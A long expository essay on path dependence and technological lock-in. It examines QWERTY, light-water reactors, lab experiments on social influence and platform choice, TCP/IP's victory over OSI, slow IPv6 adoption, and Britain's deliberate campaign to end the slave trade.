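In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked those tests. "The evidence has been cooked," they wrote in *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in Reason. The Navy's groups of typists were not really comparable, and Dvorak, who stood to gain from the patent, was a naval officer and an expert in such studies at the time. A 1956 test for the US government found nearly the opposite of the Navy's results. Ten typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day needed more than 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. After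 that, they improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who also received extra training. Dvorak's supporters accuse the man who ran that test of bias as well.

Later ergonomic research mostly put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. If it is 5% and learning the layout takes 100 hours, someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would save about 48 hours a year and make up the training time in about two years. Someone who types for 200 hours a year would need about ten years. A sensible person could easily decline to switch on those terms, but hardly anyone would decline if they could make up the training time in ten days.

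Liebowitz and Margolis also objected that economists were using "lock-in" for very different situations. An early accident may harmlessly settle which of two equally good options everyone uses. Or people may choose as well as anyone could at the time and learn only later that something else would have been better. Railway gauge may be an example of the second situation. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. The engineers who chose early gauges could hardly have known what trains would weigh fifty years later.

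Liebowitz and Margolis counted lock-in as a market failure only when it was remediable, meaning that people stayed with an inferior option even though they knew of a better one and the gain from switching would exceed the cost. They doubted that QWERTY was such a case, or that anyone had found many.

This distinction is useful, but it makes failure very hard to show. If switching costs a little more than it is worth, they see no failure, even if everyone wishes they had started with the other option. David replied that path dependence describes how an outcome came about and doesn't require the outcome to be bad. As Lewin (2001) points out in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, QWERTY had by then become the paradigm case for the whole approach. That is probably why economists argued so fiercely about typing speeds.

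Researchers still disagree about the QWERTY keyboard. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple electronic searches to check some of the supposed myths about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for David's account. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, hold that David's article also entrenched some misconceptions. They regard the layout as efficient design rather than an accident.

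If Sholes's layout solved a real problem with jamming type bars, QWERTY's early success was less like Arthur's coin tosses than David's readers tend to assume. David's account of why the layout lasted still holds up well. Typists kept learning QWERTY because the machines had it, even long after the jamming type bars were gone. But the claim that this caused a large, avoidable loss has not survived. Anyone with a computer can now switch to Dvorak in the settings for free, and very few people do.

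### The submarine reactor that went ashore

A poor choice of nuclear reactor could do far more harm than a keyboard that slows typing by a few per cent. Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow down neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their main early rivals were gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, which Britain and France developed, and Canadian reactors that used heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen. These rivals could run on natural uranium. Light water absorbs more neutrons, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could already make because of its weapons programme.

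In his 1990 study, the standard account of this contest, Robin Cowan traced light water's head start to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and in 1955 the *Nautilus* put to sea with a reactor cooled by pressurised water. Westinghouse, which had built that reactor, then adapted a naval design for the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which began to supply electricity in 1957. The US government wanted a civilian plant quickly, and American engineers knew this design best.

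The US government then paid for much of the development and offered European buyers enriched fuel on generous terms. In 1963 General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price. Over the next few years, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen such plants at a heavy loss, hoping to recover the money from later orders. American utilities took the low prices as a sign that nuclear power had become cheap and ordered dozens more.

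Britain and France tried for 15 years to make gas-graphite reactors the world's standard, according to a passage by the energy researchers Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian reprinted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The French atomic energy commission sold the last such plant, to Spain, in 1967. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only potential competitor left.

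However, an early lead in power stations did not decide this contest. According to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Light water was ahead in naval experience, public money and manufacturers willing to sell at a loss. Someone applying Arthur's model in 1960 by counting civilian plants could have bet on the wrong reactor. The Navy's choice was also not a small random event, though its reasons had little to do with supplying cities with electricity.

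It is also unclear that the better reactor lost. Cowan reported that light water was widely considered inferior to other designs, but several of those designs have since done badly. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965, but it didn't generate electricity until 1983. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, which used helium gas, was out of action so often that its owner shut it down in 1989. Canada's heavy-water reactors have a much better record, but heavy water is expensive.

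These comparisons are unfair because engineers spent decades correcting the faults of light-water reactors and had far fewer chances to improve the other designs. A gas-cooled reactor with as many orders might have been better or worse than today's light-water plants. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice may be regrettable in hindsight, but there is little evidence that buyers knowingly passed up a better reactor available at a reasonable price.

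### Running history more than once

Historians can't rerun the 1950s to see whether another reactor would have won, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something like this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

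A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any differences between the worlds came from the participants' own choices.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in random positions and once with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, in all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose alone. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the songs were ranked by popularity.

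Quality, measured by downloads among the people who chose alone, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 among people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another.

The rankings would have differed somewhat between worlds even if nobody had influenced anybody, because the average song in the first experiment got only about 17 downloads per world. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the people who chose alone into random halves a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. The two experiments are harder to compare with each other, because 36% of the participants were female in the first and 74% in the second, though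 the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

The songs show path dependence but not lock-in, since a listener who prefers an unpopular song can download it. Someone who leaves a popular platform when nobody else does loses more. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan built this loss into an experiment in which four people, two of each of two types, repeatedly chose between two platforms. Like buyers and sellers in a market, each person earned more when more people of the other type chose the same platform, and less when more of their own type did. In one version, after fees, everyone earned 9 points if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone who switched alone earned 1.

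In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, only one platform, sometimes the worse one, was open for the first five rounds. Participants could then choose freely for ten rounds. They "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in sixty runs, Hossain and Morgan wrote in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). A 2010 article from HKUST, the research's home institution, presented this as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform. In *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), Hossain, Minor and Morgan again found that groups moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

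"Always" is much too strong. Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment had no increasing returns in David's sense. In Arthur's model a technology becomes more valuable with every adopter it has ever had, whereas the laboratory platforms carried over no value from one round to the next. The participants had no old skills to lose and could undo a bad move a minute later. Four people who all know the payoffs are also much easier to coordinate than millions of typists and their employers.

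Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and found that even this easy escape was fragile. With the original payoffs, the better platform kept more than 80% of users after the early rounds. They then raised one payoff from 13 to 24 points before fees. It went to a player who was on the worse platform with both people of the other type and without the rival of their own type. All four players would still have done best as a group on the better platform, and anyone who was the only one to leave it would still have earned only 1 point, but its share was below 30% in the last ten rounds.

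Heggedal and Helland think that people repeated what had paid well before, so an occasional windfall kept drawing them back to the worse platform. They also found that a period with only the worse platform open made groups significantly less likely to agree on the better one later.

Real switches are often hard to undo. When Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) made moves irreversible in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, people readily followed once somebody else had moved, but they were more reluctant to go first than theory predicted. A population can therefore fail to switch even though most of its members would follow if someone else went first.

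### What it costs to change the winner

In Arthur's model, the cost of steering the market toward one technology depends mostly on when someone tries it. In one version, buyers value the technology they prefer 2 units more than its rival, and each adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. A government that wants B to win can pay each buyer who prefers A just enough to choose B. The first such buyer needs 2 units, and the payment shrinks as B's lead grows. Half the buyers prefer B anyway, so the government spends about 10 units on average before B leads by 21 adopters and no longer needs subsidies.

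Governments know least about rival technologies when it is easiest to choose between them. David called governments "blind giants" for this reason. When Rickover chose the pressurised-water reactor, nobody had run a civilian power station on any of the competing designs.

A government that doesn't know which technology is better can pay to keep the contest open. Whenever one technology leads by 20, the government can offer the next buyer who prefers it 4 units to choose the other. This would cost only about 0.05 units per buyer on average, because the lead seldom gets that far. But buyers would lose some of the benefit of all using the same technology, so a government shouldn't do this forever.

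Waiting costs far more. Once A leads by 500, a buyer who prefers B would have to be paid 48 units to choose it, and one who prefers A would have to be paid 52. Bringing the two technologies level would cost about 12,500 units, more than a thousand times what it would have cost to make B win at the start.

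## The internet: how TCP/IP beat the officially chosen standard

In the 1980s, governments tried to choose a standard for computer networking. Most backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that the United States required its own agencies to buy. By the mid-1990s OSI had lost to TCP/IP, a rival that the US military had funded and that the internet still uses.

TCP/IP and OSI are both sets of network protocols, which are rules for exchanging data, such as how to write the address on a message and what to do if part of it goes missing. Two computers that follow different protocols can't communicate even if a cable joins them, unless a third machine translates.

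If a network of 200 computers and a network of 100 adopt the same protocol and connect, 200 × 100 = 20,000 new pairs of computers can exchange data. Most pairs will never need to, but each computer on the smaller network gains 200 possible partners, while each one on the larger network gains only 100. The smaller network's operators therefore have more reason to give up their own protocol.

### Telephone companies, committees and a free terminal

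In the 1960s, Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in England independently worked out how to send data in packets, small blocks that can share a line with other people's packets. Engineers then disagreed about how much the network should do. Telephone companies wanted "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a connection before any data moves, as it does for a phone call. The French engineer Louis Pouzin preferred "datagrams", packets that travel separately with no connection set up first.

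*The Internet That Wasn't*, by the historian Andrew Russell (2013), describes how an international group of researchers agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975 and offered it to the telephone companies' standards committee. The committee rejected it as too risky and published its own virtual-circuit standard, X.25, in 1976. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He and Robert Kahn had already published the design that became TCP/IP, which drew on Pouzin's datagrams. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that they all arrive and puts them in order.

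OSI began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization to set up a new committee. They wanted equipment from different makers to work together, which would also weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. The committee planned standards for everything from cables to email.

France also built a complete national service, Minitel. In 1982 its telephone administration began to roll out small Minitel terminals, which it gave to households for free. People used them to look up phone numbers, book train tickets and chat with strangers, and paid through their phone bills. By the early 1990s France had more than six million terminals. Private firms could sell services on Minitel, but only through the state's X.25 network and billing system. Britain and West Germany ran their own national services on different technical standards.

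### Two hundred machines and a deadline

ARPA's own network, the ARPANET, had run since 1969 on an older protocol called NCP. In November 1981, *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set out how the network's roughly 200 host computers would switch to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. Until then, a few machines that used both protocols would relay messages between those that used only one.

Jon Postel worried about overloading these relays. He estimated their load by multiplying the number of NCP-only machines by the number of TCP-only machines, the same calculation as for joining two networks. If the 200 computers had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. He expected many to use both protocols for a while, which would keep the peak to 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. He called these numbers rather speculative.

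On the scheduled day, ARPA stopped supporting NCP, and its contractors had to use TCP/IP to stay connected. TCP/IP replaced NCP even though everyone on the network had originally used NCP, because one agency ran the network and funded most users' research. Wide use protects a protocol from replacement only if its users have to decide separately whether to switch.

ARPA also paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed to other universities. A computer science department could therefore get working network software along with its operating system. OSI's committees published their general model as an international standard only in 1984, and standards for particular tasks followed.

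In 1985 the US National Science Foundation hired Dennis Jennings to set up NSFNET, a network linking five supercomputer centres. According to Living Internet, he decided that it would serve researchers in general, connect regional networks, and use TCP/IP. Communications of the ACM calls the choice of protocol "critical and controversial". The internet engineer Scott Bradner (2024), in *Politics behind the Internet*, recalls that Jennings insisted on TCP/IP alone. Universities that wanted to use NSFNET therefore had a strong reason to install TCP/IP. NSFNET connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995, so the number more than doubled each year on average.

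TCP/IP could also run over rival networks. CSNET, an earlier research network, sent some of its traffic over public X.25 services. Telephone companies could keep selling X.25 connections as one kind of link among many, even after X.25 had lost its chance to become the standard that joined them all.

### A mandate that nobody had to obey

According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), the governments of almost every other country actively opposed the internet because they saw it as non-standard American technology. Large companies backed OSI too. Digital Equipment, a leading computer maker, moved its networking system to OSI in 1987, as the Computer History Museum notes.

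Even the Defense Department endorsed a 1985 recommendation to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI. The US government then adopted GOSIP, a purchasing rule that from August 1990 required federal agencies to ask for OSI products when they bought network equipment.

This rule was much weaker than ARPA's 1983 order. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, August 1990) set out what the rule did and didn't require. Cerf had co-invented TCP/IP, but he was writing for an internet board officially committed to accommodating OSI. The rule applied to new networks and major upgrades, but agencies could also buy other protocols, and agency heads could waive the requirement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the rule, was not responsible for enforcing it.

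An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI software and still keep using TCP/IP. A trade report by Tech Monitor cites unnamed observers who claimed that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule was never unwrapped. That is hearsay, but the rule gave agencies no reason to use the technology. The government dropped the requirement in May 1995 through NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), which let agencies choose internet standards instead.

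### Was TCP/IP better, or just earlier and subsidised?

For someone who had to connect computers from different makers in the late 1980s, TCP/IP was clearly the better product. It worked, while OSI's standards for routing, directories and network management were still incomplete in 1990, according to Cerf and Mills. OSI also allowed so many options that two products could follow the standards and still be incompatible. GOSIP was partly an attempt to fix this by specifying which options to use.

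Russell (2014), in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, blames OSI's defeat on the way its backers made decisions. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose delegates skilfully steered the discussions to suit its own business. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees included both. Delegates argued over whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". TCP/IP's designers worked within a small community of ARPA contractors, so they had far fewer people to satisfy.

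Price mattered as well. Companies could use the internet protocols for free, but they had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards, one at a time, before they could make OSI products. A former IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, and asked which one a company's head of computing would choose. However, TCP/IP was free only because the US government had paid for it over many years.

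TCP/IP also had more users. In *OSI*, a mailing-list post about Russell's article, Noel Chiappa (2013) finds the history accurate but thinks it puts too much weight on committees. He considers TCP/IP's head start "a Big Deal", because a network is more useful when it already connects more people.

But a head start and public money don't fully explain why TCP/IP won. Minitel had both, and in the 1980s it reached far more homes than the internet did. However, it led only in France, whereas TCP/IP could join networks that different organisations had built for different purposes. OSI also had plenty of official support, but much of it went into meetings and purchasing rules, while ARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for software and networks that people could use immediately.

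None of this shows that TCP/IP was the better design. OSI had much longer addresses, and TCP/IP's short ones soon became a serious problem. In 1992 several leaders of the internet's standards bodies recommended an OSI protocol as the basis for replacing IP. Russell describes hundreds of engineers howling in protest and throwing those leaders out for heresy. In *OSI* (2013), Dave Crocker, who sat on one of the internet's steering groups at the time, calls this account a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that people were angry because the leaders had chosen it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

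Some common protocol would probably have spread widely, because separate networks had so much to gain from joining. That looks like convergence, but which protocol spread depended much more on timing. If OSI's committees had finished a simple, cheap version by 1983, TCP/IP might now be little known outside the history of military research.

### Planned parts and an unplanned whole

Public bodies planned or paid for most of these rivals. ARPA fully planned the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP, since it intended every machine there to switch and could require it. But it had that power over only a few hundred computers.

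OSI's supporters intended it to be used worldwide. They could write standards and tell government departments what to buy, but they couldn't make people use what the departments bought. The agencies that made TCP/IP common had narrower aims. The Defense Department wanted its own networks to work together, and was officially preparing to leave TCP/IP just as others were adopting it. NSFNET was for researchers and didn't allow commercial traffic until 1992.

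After ARPA's order of 1983, TCP/IP spread almost entirely by imitation. Its success was heavily steered, although nobody planned it. Jennings's choice in 1985 probably did more to decide the winner than GOSIP did five years later. This fits Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which a much smaller push can decide the outcome before one side has a large lead.

### Thirty years of trying to leave

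IP has been hard to replace, as the history of its addresses shows. An IP address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990 the internet was doubling every year, and its most sought-after blocks of addresses looked likely to run out in 1994, according to Geoff Huston's *How We Measure* (2025). Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, which hands out addresses in Asia and the Pacific.

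Engineers responded by designing a new version, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. They had defined it by 1996, and APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) dates the first complete specification to December 1998. Huston (2025) recalls in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody imagined the change could take longer than five years.

The old version, IPv4, persisted partly because it can't communicate directly with IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses don't fit in IPv4's 32-bit address fields. Anyone who adopts IPv6 therefore needs a way to reach IPv4 machines until nearly everyone else has adopted it too. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, adds that early adopters gained little because the new version did much the same job as the old one.

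Network operators also made the old addresses go further by using network address translation. It lets all the devices in a home share one public address, while the router keeps track of which connection belongs to which device. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion addresses this way. Services that couldn't work with shared addresses died out, which left people with less reason to want IPv6.

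The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. By then nobody could set a deadline for the whole internet to switch protocols, as ARPA had for its 200 machines. Organisations kept using IPv4 and began to buy and sell the addresses they already had.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that IPv6 is only about halfway there:

| Source | What it measures | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users who reach its services over IPv6 | 50.1% on 28 March |
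| APNIC | Users able to use IPv6, weighted by each country's number of internet users | 42% in April |
| Internet Society | Average of several sources | 43% |
| Seattle Internet Exchange | Traffic between networks that meet there | about 10% |

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports the first and third of these. It also gives figures for individual countries, ranging from 73% in France and 72% in India to 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. According to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), APNIC's figure is probably lower than Google's because of the weighting. A reader commenting on that article points out that Google doesn't measure China and guesses that the true figure is 65–75%. That seems too high, since APNIC's weighting includes China.

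Randy Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, uses the Seattle figure to warn that people watching YouTube do not represent the whole internet. But the exchange figure is also biased, because large video companies keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks, so much of their IPv6 traffic never passes through an exchange.

APNIC rejects the idea that the slow adoption of IPv6 means it has failed. Older providers had already spent heavily on IPv4 and wanted a return on that investment, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

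Another reader of the same article estimates that IPv6 adoption has risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. If that continues from 42%, adoption will reach 100% around 2043, close to Huston's projection of 2045. If adoption instead follows the S-curve that a constant advantage would produce, it will reach 90% around 2045 but 99% only around 2062.

Even these figures understate the lock-in, because they count everyone who has gained IPv6, whether or not they have given up IPv4. About half of the world's internet users have IPv6, but almost all of them still need some way to reach services that use only IPv4.

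### What the protocol left open

Only a thin layer of the internet, which includes IP, is this hard to replace. Below it, companies have replaced telephone lines with optical fibre and mobile networks. Above it, Tim Berners-Lee could release the World Wide Web in 1991 without anyone redesigning the network.

QUIC, a protocol that Google developed in the 2010s, has now replaced even TCP for much of the Web's traffic. Google controlled both a popular browser and its own websites, so it could upgrade both ends of a connection and benefit immediately. Nobody else had to switch first, which was the main advantage QUIC had over IPv6.

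TCP/IP's success did even less to settle how far governments could control the internet. China had been fully connected since 1994 and used the same protocols as everyone else, but from 1996 its government required all international traffic to pass through state-approved gateways, where officials could later filter it. Even so, in March 2000 US President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

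The filters use ordinary features of the internet. They can discard packets addressed to a banned site, or give a false answer when a computer looks up the site's address. They can also break a connection by forging the TCP message that ends one. In 2006 Richard Clayton, Steven Murdoch and Robert Watson, researchers at the University of Cambridge, showed that banned material still got through if the computers at both ends ignored the forged messages. Most people's computers don't ignore them, so the method works well enough.

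Much of China's control over the internet works through companies rather than the network. Internet companies need licences, and the government holds them responsible for what their users post. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together to protest, even if those posts supported the government. The address on a packet doesn't show which kind of post is inside, so companies hired large numbers of people to read the posts.

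Censorship on Minitel and on the Chinese internet depended much more on the government than on the protocol. Minitel ran through a state telephone company that could easily have cut off any service it disliked, yet France allowed a huge trade in erotic chat. China censors far more, on a network that many people thought nobody could censor.

The protocols do affect how hard it is for governments to control the internet, and so does timing. China set up its gateways when far fewer than a million people there were online, and domestic companies later offered replacements for the foreign sites it blocked. Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, when many Russians and their businesses already relied on foreign services. Telegram kept moving to new addresses at Amazon and Google, so the regulator blocked millions of those addresses and broke many unrelated websites. It lifted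 the ban two years later. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram.

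## The slave trade: how a profitable practice was ended on purpose

The governments that backed OSI tried to choose a winner before the market did. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a harder test of steering, because slavery was already ancient, widespread and profitable when the campaign began. Greeks and Romans kept slaves, Vikings raided for them, and traders marched captives across the Sahara for as long as anyone kept records. On a simple selection account, slavery should have survived, and any country that gave it up should have lost business to countries that didn't.

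The second prediction came true. Britain left the trade in 1807, and its rivals took over much of the business. But by 1867 the Atlantic trade had almost ended, and by 1888 every country in the Americas had abolished slavery itself.

### Was slavery already dying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped start the Industrial Revolution, and that British capitalists turned against slavery once it was no longer useful to them. If he was right, abolition was ordinary selection, and the campaigners were demanding a change that economic interests already favored.

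Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain gave up the slave trade when British slavery was at the height of its potential. Figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, support him. British ships carried 52% of the captives transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, as Parliament was voting for abolition.

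Few historians still accept Williams's claim that slavery was in decline, but other parts of his argument have more support. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, found that the parts of Britain with more slaveholding wealth had less agriculture and were closer to cotton mills, and concluded that this wealth sped up industrialisation. Eltis and Engerman (2000), in *The Importance of Slavery and the Slave Trade to Industrializing Britain*, had thought sugar and the slave trade too small to matter much. Wright (2020) defends Williams's view that industry no longer needed slavery by the nineteenth century. Free farmers could grow cotton efficiently, and the price of cotton returned to its prewar level after the American Civil War and emancipation.

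Wright's evidence suggests that the mills could do without slavery, but this gave slaveholders no reason to free anyone. A practice can be useless to an economy as a whole and still make money for the people who control it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

### A minority that could swing elections

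The Quakers, a Christian group with no priesthood to silence dissenters, were the first community to challenge slavery consistently. By the 1770s, Quakers in Pennsylvania were expelling members who kept slaves. Brown points out that these Quakers lived where slavery existed but the economy didn't depend on it. Quakers in Barbados, a sugar colony, never became important abolitionists.

In 1787 a small committee in London began a national campaign against the slave trade. By 1792 the campaign had helped to produce 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men. The House of Commons voted for abolition, but the House of Lords shelved the measure. Then the French Revolution made conservatives afraid of any reform. The campaigners won in 1807, under a sympathetic government that lasted about a year.

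Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaigners' willingness to pay for abolition to religion. Many were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery. Dissenters were never close to a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither could safely offend them.

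Slavery continued after the trade stopped, though the campaigners had expected it to die out. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica. Planters' militias killed hundreds of them and burned missionaries' chapels, which outraged Dissenters in Britain. In 1833 Parliament received petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures and voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The enslaved people received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until another campaign ended that arrangement in 1838.

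### Closing the trade by force

Britain's example did little to persuade other countries. Slavers still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 who landed in the 1790s. Most of the trading states formally agreed to stop, but they resisted letting British warships search their vessels, so slavers changed flags to avoid searches.

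Britain kept fewer than ten ships on patrol off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. The navy freed roughly 150,000 people over the whole campaign, a small fraction of those shipped. Forcing governments to close their markets worked much better. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil then began to enforce its own ban, and the number of enslaved people brought in fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to a few thousand in 1851. Cuba, under similar pressure, banned further imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

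These methods worked only on weaker countries. When Britain tried to check ships flying the American flag in 1841, it backed down after fierce opposition. France suspended its search agreement in 1845 and left the trade only after its 1848 revolution. The United States agreed to searches in 1862, during its civil war. Moral campaigners can therefore end a profitable practice, but here they did so by gaining control of the world's most powerful navy. This case is poor evidence that campaigners can succeed without that kind of power.

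Britain also undermined its own effort to end the slave trade when, in 1846, it stopped taxing slave-grown sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that British consumers gained considerably from the extra trade with slave economies. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba boomed, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

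From the mid-1840s, however, treaties against the trade spread across several continents. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing consensus that slavery was a crime against humanity. The few countries that still allowed slavery were finding it harder to do so. As Brown points out, Britain and other European powers later used opposition to slavery to justify colonising Africa, which helped to excuse other abuses.

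### What did it cost Britain?

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Over sixty years, that is slightly more than one year's income. The estimate includes both what Britain spent and the business it lost by giving up the slave trade and slave labour.

| Source of loss | Share of national income (yearly average) |
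|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trading itself, and goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
| Smaller sales of British goods in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Smaller sales of British goods in the West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

These items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left it out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice.

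The patrols cost little. Most of the estimate is lost trade, which overstates the damage if ships, sailors and money were put to other uses. The compensation was also partly a transfer within Britain, because many slaveholders lived there. But even half of 1.78% would be almost four times the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

People at the time knew the campaign was expensive, and some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes an analysis by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on the patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting them. This finding fits Drescher's account much better than Williams's.

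### Revolt and war

In 1791 enslaved people rebelled in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. By 1793 they had forced French officials there to declare them free, and France extended emancipation to its other colonies the next year. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, but the former slaves defeated the army he sent and founded Haiti in 1804. Slavery still remained profitable elsewhere. Drescher notes that planters around the Caribbean expanded to replace the lost output.

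The United States banned slave imports from 1808, but this did not end slavery. The enslaved population kept growing through births, from about 1.2 million in 1810 to about 4 million in 1860. Slavery ended only after a civil war that killed around 700,000 soldiers. During the war, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to the Union army's lines, and about 180,000 Black men fought for the Union. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution abolished slavery in 1865.

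In Cuba and Brazil, deaths among enslaved people generally outnumbered births, so slavery began to shrink once imports stopped. Cuban rebels offered freedom to slaves who joined their war against Spain in 1868. Spain responded with a law freeing newborn children in 1870, and it ended slavery on the island in 1886. Brazil freed newborn children from 1871. By 1887 so many enslaved people were leaving plantations, and the army was doing so little to stop them, that slaveholders could no longer control them. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888.

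### Might it have survived?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that slavery might have survived to the present day. He argues that machines would not have made it pointless, because sugar and cotton took a long time to mechanise and slaveholders also used people as servants, craftsmen and sexual captives. Societies can also live with moral inconsistencies for a very long time. Abolition happened in essentially one worldwide wave, so there are no independent cases from which to judge how likely it was.

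MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, who thinks the least likely step was starting a movement at all. During the American Revolution, Britons and Americans blamed each other for slavery, which made it a political issue. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, their planters would have been a much larger lobby against reform. Brown told 80,000 Hours that success became far more likely once a movement existed.

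According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. That is a weak claim, since an event with a 95% chance of happening isn't inevitable either. On 80,000 Hours, Brown called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely". But in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says he isn't claiming that today's consensus against slavery was unlikely, only that it wasn't bound to happen.

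The richest states of eighteenth-century Europe had free workers at home and slaves in their colonies, and grew strong with both. This is evidence against the argument that competition between states would have eliminated slavery eventually because societies with free labour were richer and stronger. The best example for that argument is the American Civil War, in which the Union had more than twice the Confederacy's population and roughly nine tenths of the country's manufacturing. The Union's strength explains why it won, but not why so many Northerners had come to oppose slavery, and without their opposition there would have been no war.

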